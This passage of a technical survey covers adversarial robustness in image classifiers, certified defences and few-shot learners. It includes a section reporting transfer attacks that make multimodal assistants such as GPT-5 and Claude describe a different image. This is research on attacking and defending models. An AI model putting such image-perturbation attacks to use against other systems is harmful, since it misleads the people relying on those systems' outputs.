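Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). They divided the images a classifier gets wrong under attack into those it misclassifies even without an attack and those it misclassifies only when they are perturbed. The TRADES model on *RobustBench* has a clean accuracy of 84.92% and a robust accuracy of 53.08%, so it misclassifies 15.08% of images without an attack and another 31.84% only when they are perturbed.

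The training loss has a term for each:

$$\text{loss}(\theta, x, y) + \beta\,\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \text{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big).$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the list of class probabilities for image $x$, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists are identical and grows as they become more different. The second term does not use the correct label and penalises any change in the probabilities. The developer chooses $\beta$, the weight on stability relative to accuracy. In the original experiments, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from about 49% to 57%.

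A higher $\beta$ doesn't always make a model more robust. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer with five values of $\beta$. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with $\beta = 3$, where clean accuracy was 94.35%. With $\beta = 6$, robust accuracy fell to 70.69% and clean accuracy to 93.07%.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

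Adversarial training requires a lot of computation, which made other defences attractive. Many of them seemed to work because they broke the gradients that attackers use. One example is thermometer encoding, which Buckman, Roy and colleagues published in 2018. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips one digit. The gradient of the encoding is therefore zero almost everywhere, so ordinary PGD cannot use it to find an attack.

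Buckman and colleagues combined the encoding with adversarial training, tested it with an attack they had designed for such encodings, and reported 79.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of about 8/255. The previous best was 50%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then attacked this defense in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They kept the real encoding in the forward pass but replaced its steps with a smooth ramp of roughly the same shape in the backward pass, which gave PGD a usable slope. Accuracy fell to 30%, well below what adversarial training had achieved without the encoding.

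"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on broken gradients. Its attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. Some, such as thermometer encoding, had steps with no slope. Others made random changes to the image or network, which an attacker can counter by averaging the gradient over many random draws. Others ran long iterative computations that made gradients vanish or explode. One warning sign of broken gradients is that an attack without gradients succeeds more often than one with them, since full knowledge of the model should only help.

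*RobustBench* therefore accepts only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, contain no randomness and run no optimisation loop when they classify an image. A standard test is still not sufficient for defences that meet these rules. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, even though the defenders had tried adaptive attacks of their own. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) counts eight models whose robust accuracy fell by more than 30 percentage points in the AutoAttack retest of 49.

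### A guarantee from random noise

Testing a defence with attacks can prove that it fails, but not that it works. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size changes the classifier's answer. The best-known method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

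The method adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with an ordinary network and returns the most common answer. If the network gives the top class to a share $p > 1/2$ of all possible noisy copies, the smoothed answer cannot change for any perturbation with

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$, a share of 90% guarantees a radius of $0.25 \times 1.28 = 0.32$, and a share of 99% guarantees 0.58.

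The proof assumes the worst network consistent with the observed share. Perturbing the image moves the centre of the noise cloud. For a share of 90%, the worst network has a flat boundary $1.28\sigma$ from the original centre, with the top class on the near side, and the attacker moves the centre straight towards it. The share stays above one half until the centre reaches the boundary. Any other network with the same share is at least as safe, so the guarantee holds without knowing the network's weights.

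In practice, the share has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Even if all the copies agree, this procedure can't certify a radius above about $3.8\sigma$. More noise raises this limit but makes images harder to classify. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 67% at $\sigma = 0.25$ to 44% at $\sigma = 1$.

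Their best certified accuracy on ImageNet was 49% for perturbations with an L2 norm below 0.5. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image, changes each value by only a third of a brightness level. The usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 per value allows L2 norms up to 6.1, so the certificate covers only a small part of the perturbations that standard attacks may use.

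### Larger models and synthetic images

The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with L-infinity budgets.

| Test and budget | Model | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| | WideResNet, TRADES, 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| | WideResNet, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| | Vision transformer, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
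| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| | ResNet-50, adversarial training, 2020 | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| | Swin-L, a transformer, 2023 | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| | Vision transformer, a billion parameters, 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The 2024 WideResNet is from Bartoldson and colleagues, and the 2025 transformer is from Wu and colleagues. The largest ImageNet model is from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* by Wang, Li and colleagues (2024). The other figures are from *RobustBench*.

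Results with smaller networks remain far lower. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) lists a recent defence on a medium-sized WideResNet that reached 86.36% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 48.10% under AutoAttack.

Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 comes from training on synthetic images. Developers make these with diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures step by step. Wu and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images in training. With only real images, a vision transformer had a clean accuracy of 77.16% and a robust accuracy of 56.85% under 40-step PGD. With nine synthetic images for every real one, these rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. This fits the theory that robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning. Longer training also helped, and they trained their best model for 10,000 passes over the data.

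On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues used real images from the web. They pre-trained on shrunken images with mostly one-step attacks, then finished with a short stage of full-sized images and three-step attacks. Robust accuracy after the final stage was 52.5% whether pre-training used one-step or three-step attacks. This approach saved enough computation to train on more than a billion images. Enlarging the model raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points with ImageNet's 1.28 million standard training images, but by 2.2 points with a larger collection. The largest model also withstood L2 attacks better than earlier models did, though it was trained only against L-infinity attacks.

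Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far scale can go. They trained many WideResNets and fitted a formula that, for synthetic images of perfect quality, becomes

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $L$ is a loss that combines clean and attacked images, $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images and the other symbols are fitted constants (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in TRADES). However large $N$ and $D$ become, the loss cannot fall below $E$. The fit implies that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%. Getting there would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

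The researchers suspected that the test itself caused some of the remaining error. Their best network misclassified 2,629 attacked images, and three members of the team tried to label these themselves. Assuming that people would correctly label every image the network got right, the three members' average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The researchers judged that 727 of the misclassified images no longer clearly showed their original class, and that some of these clearly showed another. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The study is small, and its participants knew what it was about, but it suggests that a perfect score at 8/255 isn't a sensible goal.

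### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued that for some data no training method can avoid this loss. Their example has two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak, each equal to $\eta y$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1.

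With $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. One that averages the weak features is right 99.9% of the time, because the average has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01. But an attacker who may change every feature by up to 0.06 can shift each weak feature's mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$. The averaging classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time, while the strong-feature classifier is still right 95% of the time.

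They proved that if a classifier's clean accuracy is $1-\delta$ (here $\delta$ is an error rate), its robust accuracy against this attacker is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, no matter how much training data it has. Attacked inputs of one class have weak features exactly like those of the other, so a classifier that relies on the weak features enough to correct the strong one will misclassify many attacked inputs.

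Photographs may not be like the model of Tsipras and colleagues, in which the classes overlap and no function can label all examples correctly both with and without attack. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the L-infinity distance between CIFAR-10 images of different classes. Even the closest pairs were about 0.21 apart, or 54 brightness levels, and changing both images by up to eight levels closes the gap by at most 16. A function therefore exists that labels all these images correctly, with and without such an attack. Yang and colleagues attribute the conflict between accuracy and robustness to training methods, but such a function may still be very hard to learn from a limited number of images.

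The experiments show that the conflict between robustness and clean accuracy has shrunk but not disappeared. The transformer of Wu and colleagues has higher clean accuracy than the ordinary WideResNet in the table, but it has a different design and was trained on far more images. The best ordinary models reach almost 100% on CIFAR-10. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) gives a closer comparison, training the same designs with and without adversarial training. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by about ten points.

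Other methods reduce the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy by combining networks. *Generalist++* (2025) raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 64.02% to 65.48% and its robust accuracy by 0.92 points. MixedNUTS, a 2024 method on *RobustBench*, mixes the outputs of an accurate classifier and a robust one. On CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR, it has a clean accuracy of 83.08% and a robust accuracy of 41.80%, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the most robust single network on *RobustBench*. So part of the loss of accuracy is avoidable, even if some of it is inherent in the images.

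Adversarial training can lower accuracy on some kinds of corrupted images as well as on clean ones. In an example on *RobustBench*, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 74.4% of images with heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks correctly classified between 22.0% and 38.8%. However, adversarial training improves average accuracy across many kinds of corruption.

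### Models that describe images in words

Multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures, contain an image encoder that turns a picture into numbers for the language model. The encoder is vulnerable to adversarial examples, as classifiers are. An attacker usually can't compute gradients for a commercial model, but attacks made on public encoders often work on commercial models too.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, altered one image in each of 100 pairs, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, so that a model would describe the other image. They did not query the target models while making the images, yet the attack succeeded 93% of the time against GPT-5, 81% against Gemini-3.5-Flash and 64% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Letting Claude reason at length before answering lowered the attack's success rate only to 60%.

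An attack counted as successful if the similarity score between the two descriptions was at least 0.3, which is a lenient criterion. Only 19%, 16% and 10% of answers contained all three keywords of the intended picture, so the models usually took up some of the false content but seldom all of it. No earlier attack in the comparison had succeeded against Claude more than 20% of the time, although one reached 96% against GPT-5. A low success rate may therefore only mean that nobody has yet found the right attack.

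For the same reason, it is hard to tell whether newer models are more robust. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists success rates from 2023 of 22% for Google's Bard, 26% for Bing and 45% for GPT-4V, but those come from a different attack. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) used the same attack on two generations of small OpenAI models and asked them whether an altered image matched an altered caption. The attack fooled GPT-4.1 Nano 69.01% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 32.92% of the time. The rates were 68.57% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 47.44% for GPT-5 Mini.

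Adversarial training also works for CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions and supplies the encoder for many multimodal models. CLIP can classify ImageNet photographs by matching them with class names. On this task, OpenAI's original has a clean accuracy of 76.6% and a robust accuracy of zero at 4/255. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a new version on attacked images from the start, which has 74.8% clean accuracy and 60.0% robust accuracy. Earlier researchers had only retrained the finished CLIP encoder on attacked ImageNet pictures, which gave at most 42.5% robust accuracy.

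The robust version of CLIP loses only a little accuracy on ImageNet but much more on harder images. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that are difficult for classifiers, the original CLIP scores 77.5% and the robust version 46.1%, though the two also differ in size and training data. Wang and colleagues then trained a complete multimodal model, LLaVA, on attacked images. This made LLaVA more robust when its encoder was already robust, but the training collapsed with the ordinary CLIP encoder.

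## How few-shot learners adapt to a new task

The way a few-shot learner adapts to its support set determines how a change to one support image affects later predictions.

### Two nested loops

The usual split of mini-ImageNet reserves 64 of its 100 classes for meta-training, 16 for choosing settings and 20 for the final test. One round of meta-training, as Goldblum and colleagues set it out, has four parts:

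1. Draw a batch of tasks, each with a support set $S$ and a set $Q$ of labelled query images.
2. In the inner loop, adapt to each support set. This turns the shared parameters $\theta$ into task parameters $\phi = g(S)$.
3. Measure the loss of each adapted classifier on its query images.
4. In the outer loop, compute the gradient of the query loss with respect to $\theta$, working back through the adaptation, and take a small step that lowers the loss.

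In symbols, meta-training solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(S,Q)}\big[\,\mathcal{L}_Q(\phi)\,\big], \qquad \phi = g(S),$$

where $g$ depends on $\theta$. The developer keeps $\theta$ and discards $\phi$ after each task. A learner that merely memorised its support images would have a high query loss, so the outer loop favours parameters that adapt in a way that also works on new images.

Training tasks don't have to match the test exactly. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, got better results on 5-way tests by training on 20-way tasks, perhaps because harder tasks force the network to make finer distinctions. Training on small tasks may not be necessary at all, since Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026), in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, cite studies in which ordinary training on all the classes together did as well or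 better in some settings.

They also object that the standard tests are too easy, because the training and test classes come from the same collection of images. Across eight datasets, pre-training on other classes from the same dataset raised accuracy by an average of 33.41 percentage points over no pre-training, compared with 23.75 points for pre-training on a different dataset. On mini-ImageNet, the gap between the two kinds of pre-training was only 2.02 points, so the accuracies below are probably not much inflated for everyday photographs.

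### Gradient steps from a learned starting point

MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, adapts by ordinary gradient descent from a starting point that meta-training has chosen. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, write one inner step as

$$\phi = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_S(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_S$ is the loss on the support set and $\alpha$ is the step size. Further steps work the same way. The outer loop then adjusts $\theta$ to lower the query loss at $\phi$.

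Because $\phi$ already contains a gradient, the outer gradient contains second derivatives, which require an extra backward pass. When Finn and her co-authors left out the second derivatives, accuracy on 5-way 5-shot mini-ImageNet was 63.15%, compared with 63.11% for the full method, and computation was about a third faster. They suggest that the second derivatives are mostly close to zero because the networks are nearly linear over short distances. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same property to explain adversarial examples.

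MAML can change every weight, but most of the useful change happens in the final layer. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) froze all four convolutional layers of a MAML-trained network during adaptation. Accuracy fell only from 63.1% to 61.0% on 5-shot tasks and from 46.9% to 46.3% on 1-shot tasks. The final layer has to change because its five outputs stand for different classes in each task. The earlier layers mostly supply features that already suit the new classes.

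Reusing features may work less well when the new task comes from a different dataset. *Meta-ticket* (2022) points out that BOIL, a variant that adapts only the earlier layers, does better than MAML in that case.

### Class averages

Prototypical networks change no weights during adaptation. A network $h$, the feature extractor, turns each image into a list of numbers called features (1,600 of them in the mini-ImageNet experiments of Snell and colleagues). The learner averages the features of the support images in each class to get a prototype:

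$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i \in S_k} h(x_i),$$

where $S_k$ contains the support images of class $k$. It assigns a query image to the class with the nearest prototype and converts squared distances into probabilities:

$$p(y = k \mid x) = \frac{e^{-\|h(x)-c_k\|^2}}{\sum_{j} e^{-\|h(x)-c_j\|^2}}.$$

This is a linear classifier in disguise. Expanding the square gives

$$-\|h(x)-c_k\|^2 = -\|h(x)\|^2 + 2\,c_k\cdot h(x) - \|c_k\|^2.$$

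The first term is the same for every class, so it cannot affect the answer. The remaining terms form a final layer with weights $2c_k$ and constants $-\|c_k\|^2$. With this rule, Snell and colleagues reached 68.20% accuracy on 5-shot mini-ImageNet. Prototypical networks are still in use. Of the three designs Galan-Cuenca and colleagues compared in 2026, they gained the most from pre-training on a different dataset.

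### A final layer solved exactly

Each prototype depends only on the images of its own class, whereas a classifier fitted to all the classes together can also use the differences between them.

R2-D2, which Bertinetto, Torr and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers*, fits the final layer by ridge regression. Let $X$ hold the features of the support images, one row per image, and let $Y$ hold their labels, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The method finds the weights $W$ that minimise $\|XW - Y\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2$, where $\lambda$ penalises large weights. A formula gives the exact answer:

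$$W = X^T(XX^T + \lambda I)^{-1}Y.$$

R2-D2 inverts a matrix with one row and one column per support image. In a 5-way 1-shot task, this matrix is 5 by 5. The more familiar form of the solution would require inverting a 72,576 by 72,576 matrix, because each image has 72,576 features. With a small feature extractor, R2-D2 solved 10,000 such tasks in 57 seconds, compared with 24 seconds for prototypical networks and more than six and a half minutes for MAML. With a larger extractor, R2-D2 reached 68.4% accuracy on 5-shot tasks.

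*Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization* (Lee, Maji and colleagues, 2019) uses a support vector machine instead. Its method, MetaOptNet, finds the boundary with the widest margin between classes, while penalising support images that fall inside the margin. The problem has no formula for its solution, but it is convex, so a standard solver can find the single best one. Lee and colleagues rewrite the problem so that the number of unknowns is the number of support images times the number of classes. A 5-way 5-shot task therefore has 125 unknowns, regardless of how many features each image has.

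To train the feature extractor, the outer loop needs to know how the solution changes when the support features change. Let $z$ stand for those features and $v$ for the solution, including the solver's auxiliary variables. At the solution, a set of equations $F(v, z) = 0$ holds. If $z$ changes slightly, $v$ must change just enough to keep them true, which gives

$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial z} = -\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial v}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial z}.$$

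The derivative depends only on the solution, so there is no need to retrace the solver's steps.

An exact solution for the final layer can still be fragile. Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021), in *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, point out that this layer may have to learn how to weigh 2,560 features from as few as five images. They argue that this makes the classifier extremely sensitive to those images, even when the features separate the classes well.

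### Networks that read the support set

A network can also learn the adaptation procedure itself. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (Mishra, Rohaninejad and colleagues, 2017) describes SNAIL, a network whose input is a sequence of labelled support images in random order, followed by the unlabelled query image. Temporal convolutions combine each item with earlier ones at set distances, and attention layers look up earlier items by their content. The network predicts the query's label in a single forward pass. Transformers that learn from examples in their input work in a similar way.

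SNAIL reached 55.7% accuracy on 1-shot and 68.9% on 5-shot mini-ImageNet, but it used a deeper feature extractor than most competing methods. Bertinetto and colleagues report that its 5-shot accuracy was 55.2% with a shallow one. Differences between published accuracies may therefore reflect the feature extractor more than the method of adaptation.

*Fast and Flexible Multi-Task Classification Using Conditional Neural Adaptive Processes* (Requeima, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) describes CNAPs, which uses a second network to adjust the feature extractor. The developer first trains the extractor on a large dataset and freezes it. The second network then learns to read a support set and produce two numbers, $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$, for each feature map $m_i$ (a grid that records where in the image a feature occurs). The adapted extractor uses $\gamma_i m_i + \beta_i$ in place of $m_i$. These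 numbers make up less than 0.7% of the model's parameters. Another part of the network produces each class's final-layer weights from the adapted features of that class's support images, and adaptation requires no gradient steps.

An altered support image can cause errors in more ways in CNAPs than in a prototypical network. In a prototypical network, it can move only the prototype of its own class, while in CNAPs it can change the features of every image, including clean query images.

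### From a wrong answer back to the support images

All six learners fit the form $f(x, g(S))$, where $x$ is a query image and $g(S)$ is the result of adaptation:

| Learner | What $g(S)$ contains | How a support image affects it |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | All the network's weights | Through every gradient step |
| Prototypical networks | One average per class | Through its features and the average |
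| R2-D2 | Final-layer weights | Through its features and the ridge formula |
| MetaOptNet | Final-layer weights | Through its features and the solver's equations |
| CNAPs | Scales, shifts and final-layer weights | Through the network that reads the support set |
| SNAIL | The processed examples, with no new weights | Through the convolutions and attention |

A query attack holds $\phi = g(S)$ fixed and needs only $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial x$. A support image $x_i$ affects the loss on a clean query only through $\phi$. As Xu and colleagues write, the chain rule then gives

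$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial x_i}.$$

The gradient of the query loss with respect to a support image is the product of two factors. The first is how the loss changes with the adapted parameters, and the second is how those parameters change with the support image. PGD can use this product just as it uses the gradient for a query image.

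Meta-training already does most of the computation that a support attack needs. Both backpropagate the query loss through $g$, but the outer loop uses the gradient to improve $\theta$, while the attack uses it to change the support images' pixels. Designers made ridge regression and support vector machines differentiable to train feature extractors, and a white-box attacker can use the same derivatives. Derivatives of this kind also have harmless uses. *Training Data Generating Networks* (2020) differentiates the solution with respect to each training example to learn to reconstruct shapes.

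For MAML, the route back runs through every adaptation step. Let $\phi_0 = \theta$ and let $\phi_j$ be the parameters after step $j$. Differentiating the update rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \phi_j}{\partial x_i} = (I - \alpha H_{j-1})\,\frac{\partial \phi_{j-1}}{\partial x_i} - \alpha\,\frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}_S}{\partial \phi\,\partial x_i},$$

where $H_{j-1}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the support loss with respect to the parameters, and the last term is also evaluated at $\phi_{j-1}$. That term is the direct effect of the image on step $j$. The term before it carries forward the effects of earlier steps. The starting point $\theta$ does not depend on the support set, so the total is a sum with one contribution per step.

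Suppose the model has one parameter $\phi$, the support set is a single number $s$, and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(\phi - s)^2$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each step moves $\phi$ a tenth of the way towards $s$. Raising $s$ by 1 raises $\phi$ by 0.1 after one step. After two steps the rise is 0.19, with 0.1 from the second step and 0.09 remaining from the first. After five steps it is 0.41.

Finn and colleagues found that leaving out all second derivatives when training MAML hardly affected its accuracy, but a support attack on MAML needs them. The support image's direct effect on each weight update is a second derivative, so without second derivatives the gradient computed for the attack is zero. Xu and colleagues note that first derivatives are enough to attack SNAIL and prototypical networks.

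### Prototypes on a line

A prototypical network with only one feature shows the difference between the two attacks. Class A has two support images, with feature values 0 and 2, and class B has two with values 4 and 6. The class averages are 1 and 5, so the boundary is at 3. A query image from class A has the value 2.6, and the network assigns it to A with 96% probability.

A query attack that raises this feature by 0.5, to 3.1, puts the image on the wrong side of the boundary, and the probability of A falls to 31%. The attack does not affect any other query image.

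A support attack can leave the query at 2.6 and lower both A features by 1, to −1 and 1. The average of A falls to 0 and the boundary moves to 2.5, which puts the query and every other A query between 2.5 and 3 on the wrong side. The query at 2.6 now has a 27% probability of A. If the attacker also alters the B images, so that all four support features fall by 1, the averages are 0 and 4 and the boundary moves to 2.

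The attack also corrects some errors, because any B query between the old and new boundaries now gets the right label. Overall accuracy falls only if more A queries than B queries lie between the two boundaries. On a line the boundary can only slide, but with thousands of features it can also tilt, which gives the attacker many more ways to cause errors.

Averaging reduces the effect of changing a single image. If a class has $k$ support images and the feature of one changes by $\Delta$, the class average changes by $\Delta/k$ and the boundary by $\Delta/(2k)$. With two images per class, lowering one A feature by 1 moves the boundary from 3 to 2.75. With five per class and the same starting averages, it moves the boundary only to 2.9, and the attacker would have to lower that feature by 5 to reach 2.5. If the attacker lowers all $k$ features by the same amount, $k$ cancels out and extra images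 give no protection.

The perturbation budget limits only the change in pixels, and a feature extractor can turn a faint change in pixels into a large change in features. Averaging the features dilutes that change, but a single extreme value can still move the average arbitrarily far.

Not all learners dilute changes in this way. A simple support vector machine that allows no examples inside the margin puts the boundary halfway between the closest examples of the two classes. Here those are at 2 and 4, so the boundary is again at 3. Lowering the closest A example from 2 to 1 moves the boundary to 2.5, no matter how many other A examples lie below 1. Lowering the A example at 0 has no effect.

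## Altering the image to be classified

In a query attack, the few-shot learner adapts to a clean support set, and the attacker then alters the query, which is the image the learner has to classify. In *Adversarial Meta-Learning*, Yin, Tang and colleagues (2018) attacked MAML, Matching Networks and Relation Networks, none of which had a defence. They knew of no earlier tests of meta-learning against adversarial examples. Matching Networks compare the query's features with those of each support image, and Relation Networks use a trained network to score how well the query matches each class.

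They made the adversarial examples with FGSM on a separate network, VGG16, which had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs. The attack therefore relied on transfer. It used no gradients from the few-shot learners and took no account of their support sets. The table gives accuracy on 5-way 5-shot mini-ImageNet:

| Learner | Clean queries | Budget 0.2 | Budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 61.45% | 53.05% | 36.65% |
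| Matching Networks | 55.99% | 44.91% | 33.73% |
| Relation Networks | 63.85% | 55.39% | 38.37% |

With one support image per class, the larger budget cut MAML's accuracy from 48.47% to 28.63%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing.

The paper does not state the pixel scale, so the size of these perturbations is unclear and their budgets can't be compared with 8/255. A change of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 255 would vanish once the image was rounded to whole levels, and a change of 2 would exceed the whole range if the scale ran from 0 to 1.

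When Yin and colleagues altered the support images in the same way as the queries, MAML's accuracy on attacked queries at the larger budget rose from 36.65% to 45.46%. MAML had apparently learned something about the perturbations while adapting, so adaptation itself might offer some defence.

### White-box attacks on the adapted classifier

Goldblum and colleagues used a much stronger attack. They let each learner adapt to a clean support set, then ran 20-step PGD against the adapted classifier, with steps of two brightness levels and a budget of 8/255. They tested three learners on mini-ImageNet and on CIFAR-FS, a few-shot benchmark made from the small photographs of CIFAR-100. The table gives clean accuracy:

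| Task | Prototypical networks | R2-D2 | MetaOptNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-ImageNet, 5-shot | 70.23% | 73.02% | 78.12% |
| mini-ImageNet, 1-shot | 43.26% | 55.22% | 60.65% |
| CIFAR-FS, 5-shot | 79.66% | 82.81% | 84.11% |
| CIFAR-FS, 1-shot | 59.56% | 68.36% | 70.99% |

Robust accuracy was 0.00% in all twelve cases. Each figure comes from 150,000 test images, so the learner classified at most seven attacked images correctly in each case.

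MAML did no better, with its accuracy on 5-shot mini-ImageNet falling from 60.25% to 0.03%. Yin and colleagues had measured 36.65% accuracy under their one-step transfer attack, which greatly understated MAML's vulnerability.

The result does not depend on one particular attack. A multi-step version of FGSM with momentum left R2-D2 with 0.01% accuracy on mini-ImageNet and 0.39% on CIFAR-FS. Goldblum and colleagues also made adversarial examples on a different network, an adversarially trained ResNet-12, and tested R2-D2 on them. Its accuracy on CIFAR-FS was again 0.00%. Transfer attacks rarely succeed this completely, and the result means that an attacker may not need access to the few-shot learner. Perturbations made on a robust network may transfer well because they have to change features that many networks share.

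### Why a wide margin does not help

MetaOptNet's support vector machine maximizes the margin between classes, but this does not necessarily make it more resistant than the others, because the margin is measured between features, while the attacker's budget limits changes to pixels.

Suppose the features of two classes lie 10 units apart, so the best boundary is 5 units from each. If a change of eight brightness levels per pixel can push an image's features 20 units towards the other class, even the widest possible margin is too small.

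No other final layer would solve the problem. Let $h$ be the feature extractor and $c$ the classifier that adaptation puts on top of it, so that the prediction for an image $x$ is $c(h(x))$. Suppose an attacker finds a small perturbation $\delta$ that gives a picture of a cat the same features as some picture of a dog:

$$h(x_{\text{cat}} + \delta) = h(x_{\text{dog}}).$$

Then $c$ receives the same numbers for both pictures and has to give them the same label. If it labels the dog correctly, it therefore mislabels the altered cat, no matter how it was fitted or how many support images it had. In practice, the features only need to be close enough to fall on the same side of $c$'s decision boundary.

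Goldblum and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from MetaOptNet's failure: a robust method of adaptation is not enough if the learner's meta-training was ordinary.

### Adversarial training during adaptation only

MAML can change every layer during adaptation, so in principle it could repair fragile features for each new task. If it did, a developer could keep a normally meta-trained model and would not need to run attacks during meta-training.

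Goldblum and colleagues tested the idea by attacking the support images with seven-step PGD while MAML adapted to them. They used mini-ImageNet and Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. In the table, "ordinary" and "adversarial" describe only the adaptation, since the meta-training was always ordinary.

| Task | Clean, ordinary | Clean, adversarial | Robust, ordinary | Robust, adversarial |
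|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-ImageNet, 1-shot | 45.04% | 33.18% | 0.03% | 0.20% |
| mini-ImageNet, 5-shot | 60.25% | 32.45% | 0.03% | 1.55% |
| Omniglot, 1-shot | 91.50% | 91.60% | 68.46% | 74.66% |
| Omniglot, 5-shot | 97.12% | 97.71% | 82.28% | 87.94% |

On 5-shot mini-ImageNet, the defence lowered clean accuracy by almost 28 points and raised robust accuracy by about 1.5 points. The theorem of Schmidt and colleagues gives a reason to expect this, since the learner has to acquire its robustness from the support set alone. A fixed classifier is adversarially trained on tens of thousands of images, each seen many times, whereas MAML had 25 images and ten gradient steps. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of having few images from that of taking few steps, but taking many more steps on 25 images would risk overfitting.

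The gain that Yin and colleagues saw with altered support images does not contradict this result. Their perturbations came from a fixed outside network, so the same kind of pattern appeared in the support images and the queries. Goldblum and colleagues instead computed new perturbations against the adapted classifier.

### What handwritten characters can show

On Omniglot, MAML resisted most attacks without any defence, and adversarial training during adaptation made it more resistant without reducing clean accuracy. Much of this is due to the images, which show dark characters on a light background. A budget of 8/255 is too small to make a dark pixel light. Rounding every pixel to black or white would remove nearly all of the perturbation, as in the black-and-white model of Schmidt and colleagues.

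The Omniglot results show that a classifier that learns from a few examples can still have some resistance to altered images. The same algorithm with the same number of support images per class kept 82.28% accuracy on altered characters and 0.03% on altered photographs, so the kind of image matters a great deal.

The Omniglot results are poor evidence that a defence will work on photographs, where classes differ in faint textures as well as in strong outlines. The results are not very reassuring for characters either. A perturbation that rounding could remove still made the undefended 5-shot model misclassify about 15% of the images, and Goldblum and colleagues considered the 87.94% accuracy with adversarial adaptation too low for such an easy task.

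### CLIP adapted from a few images

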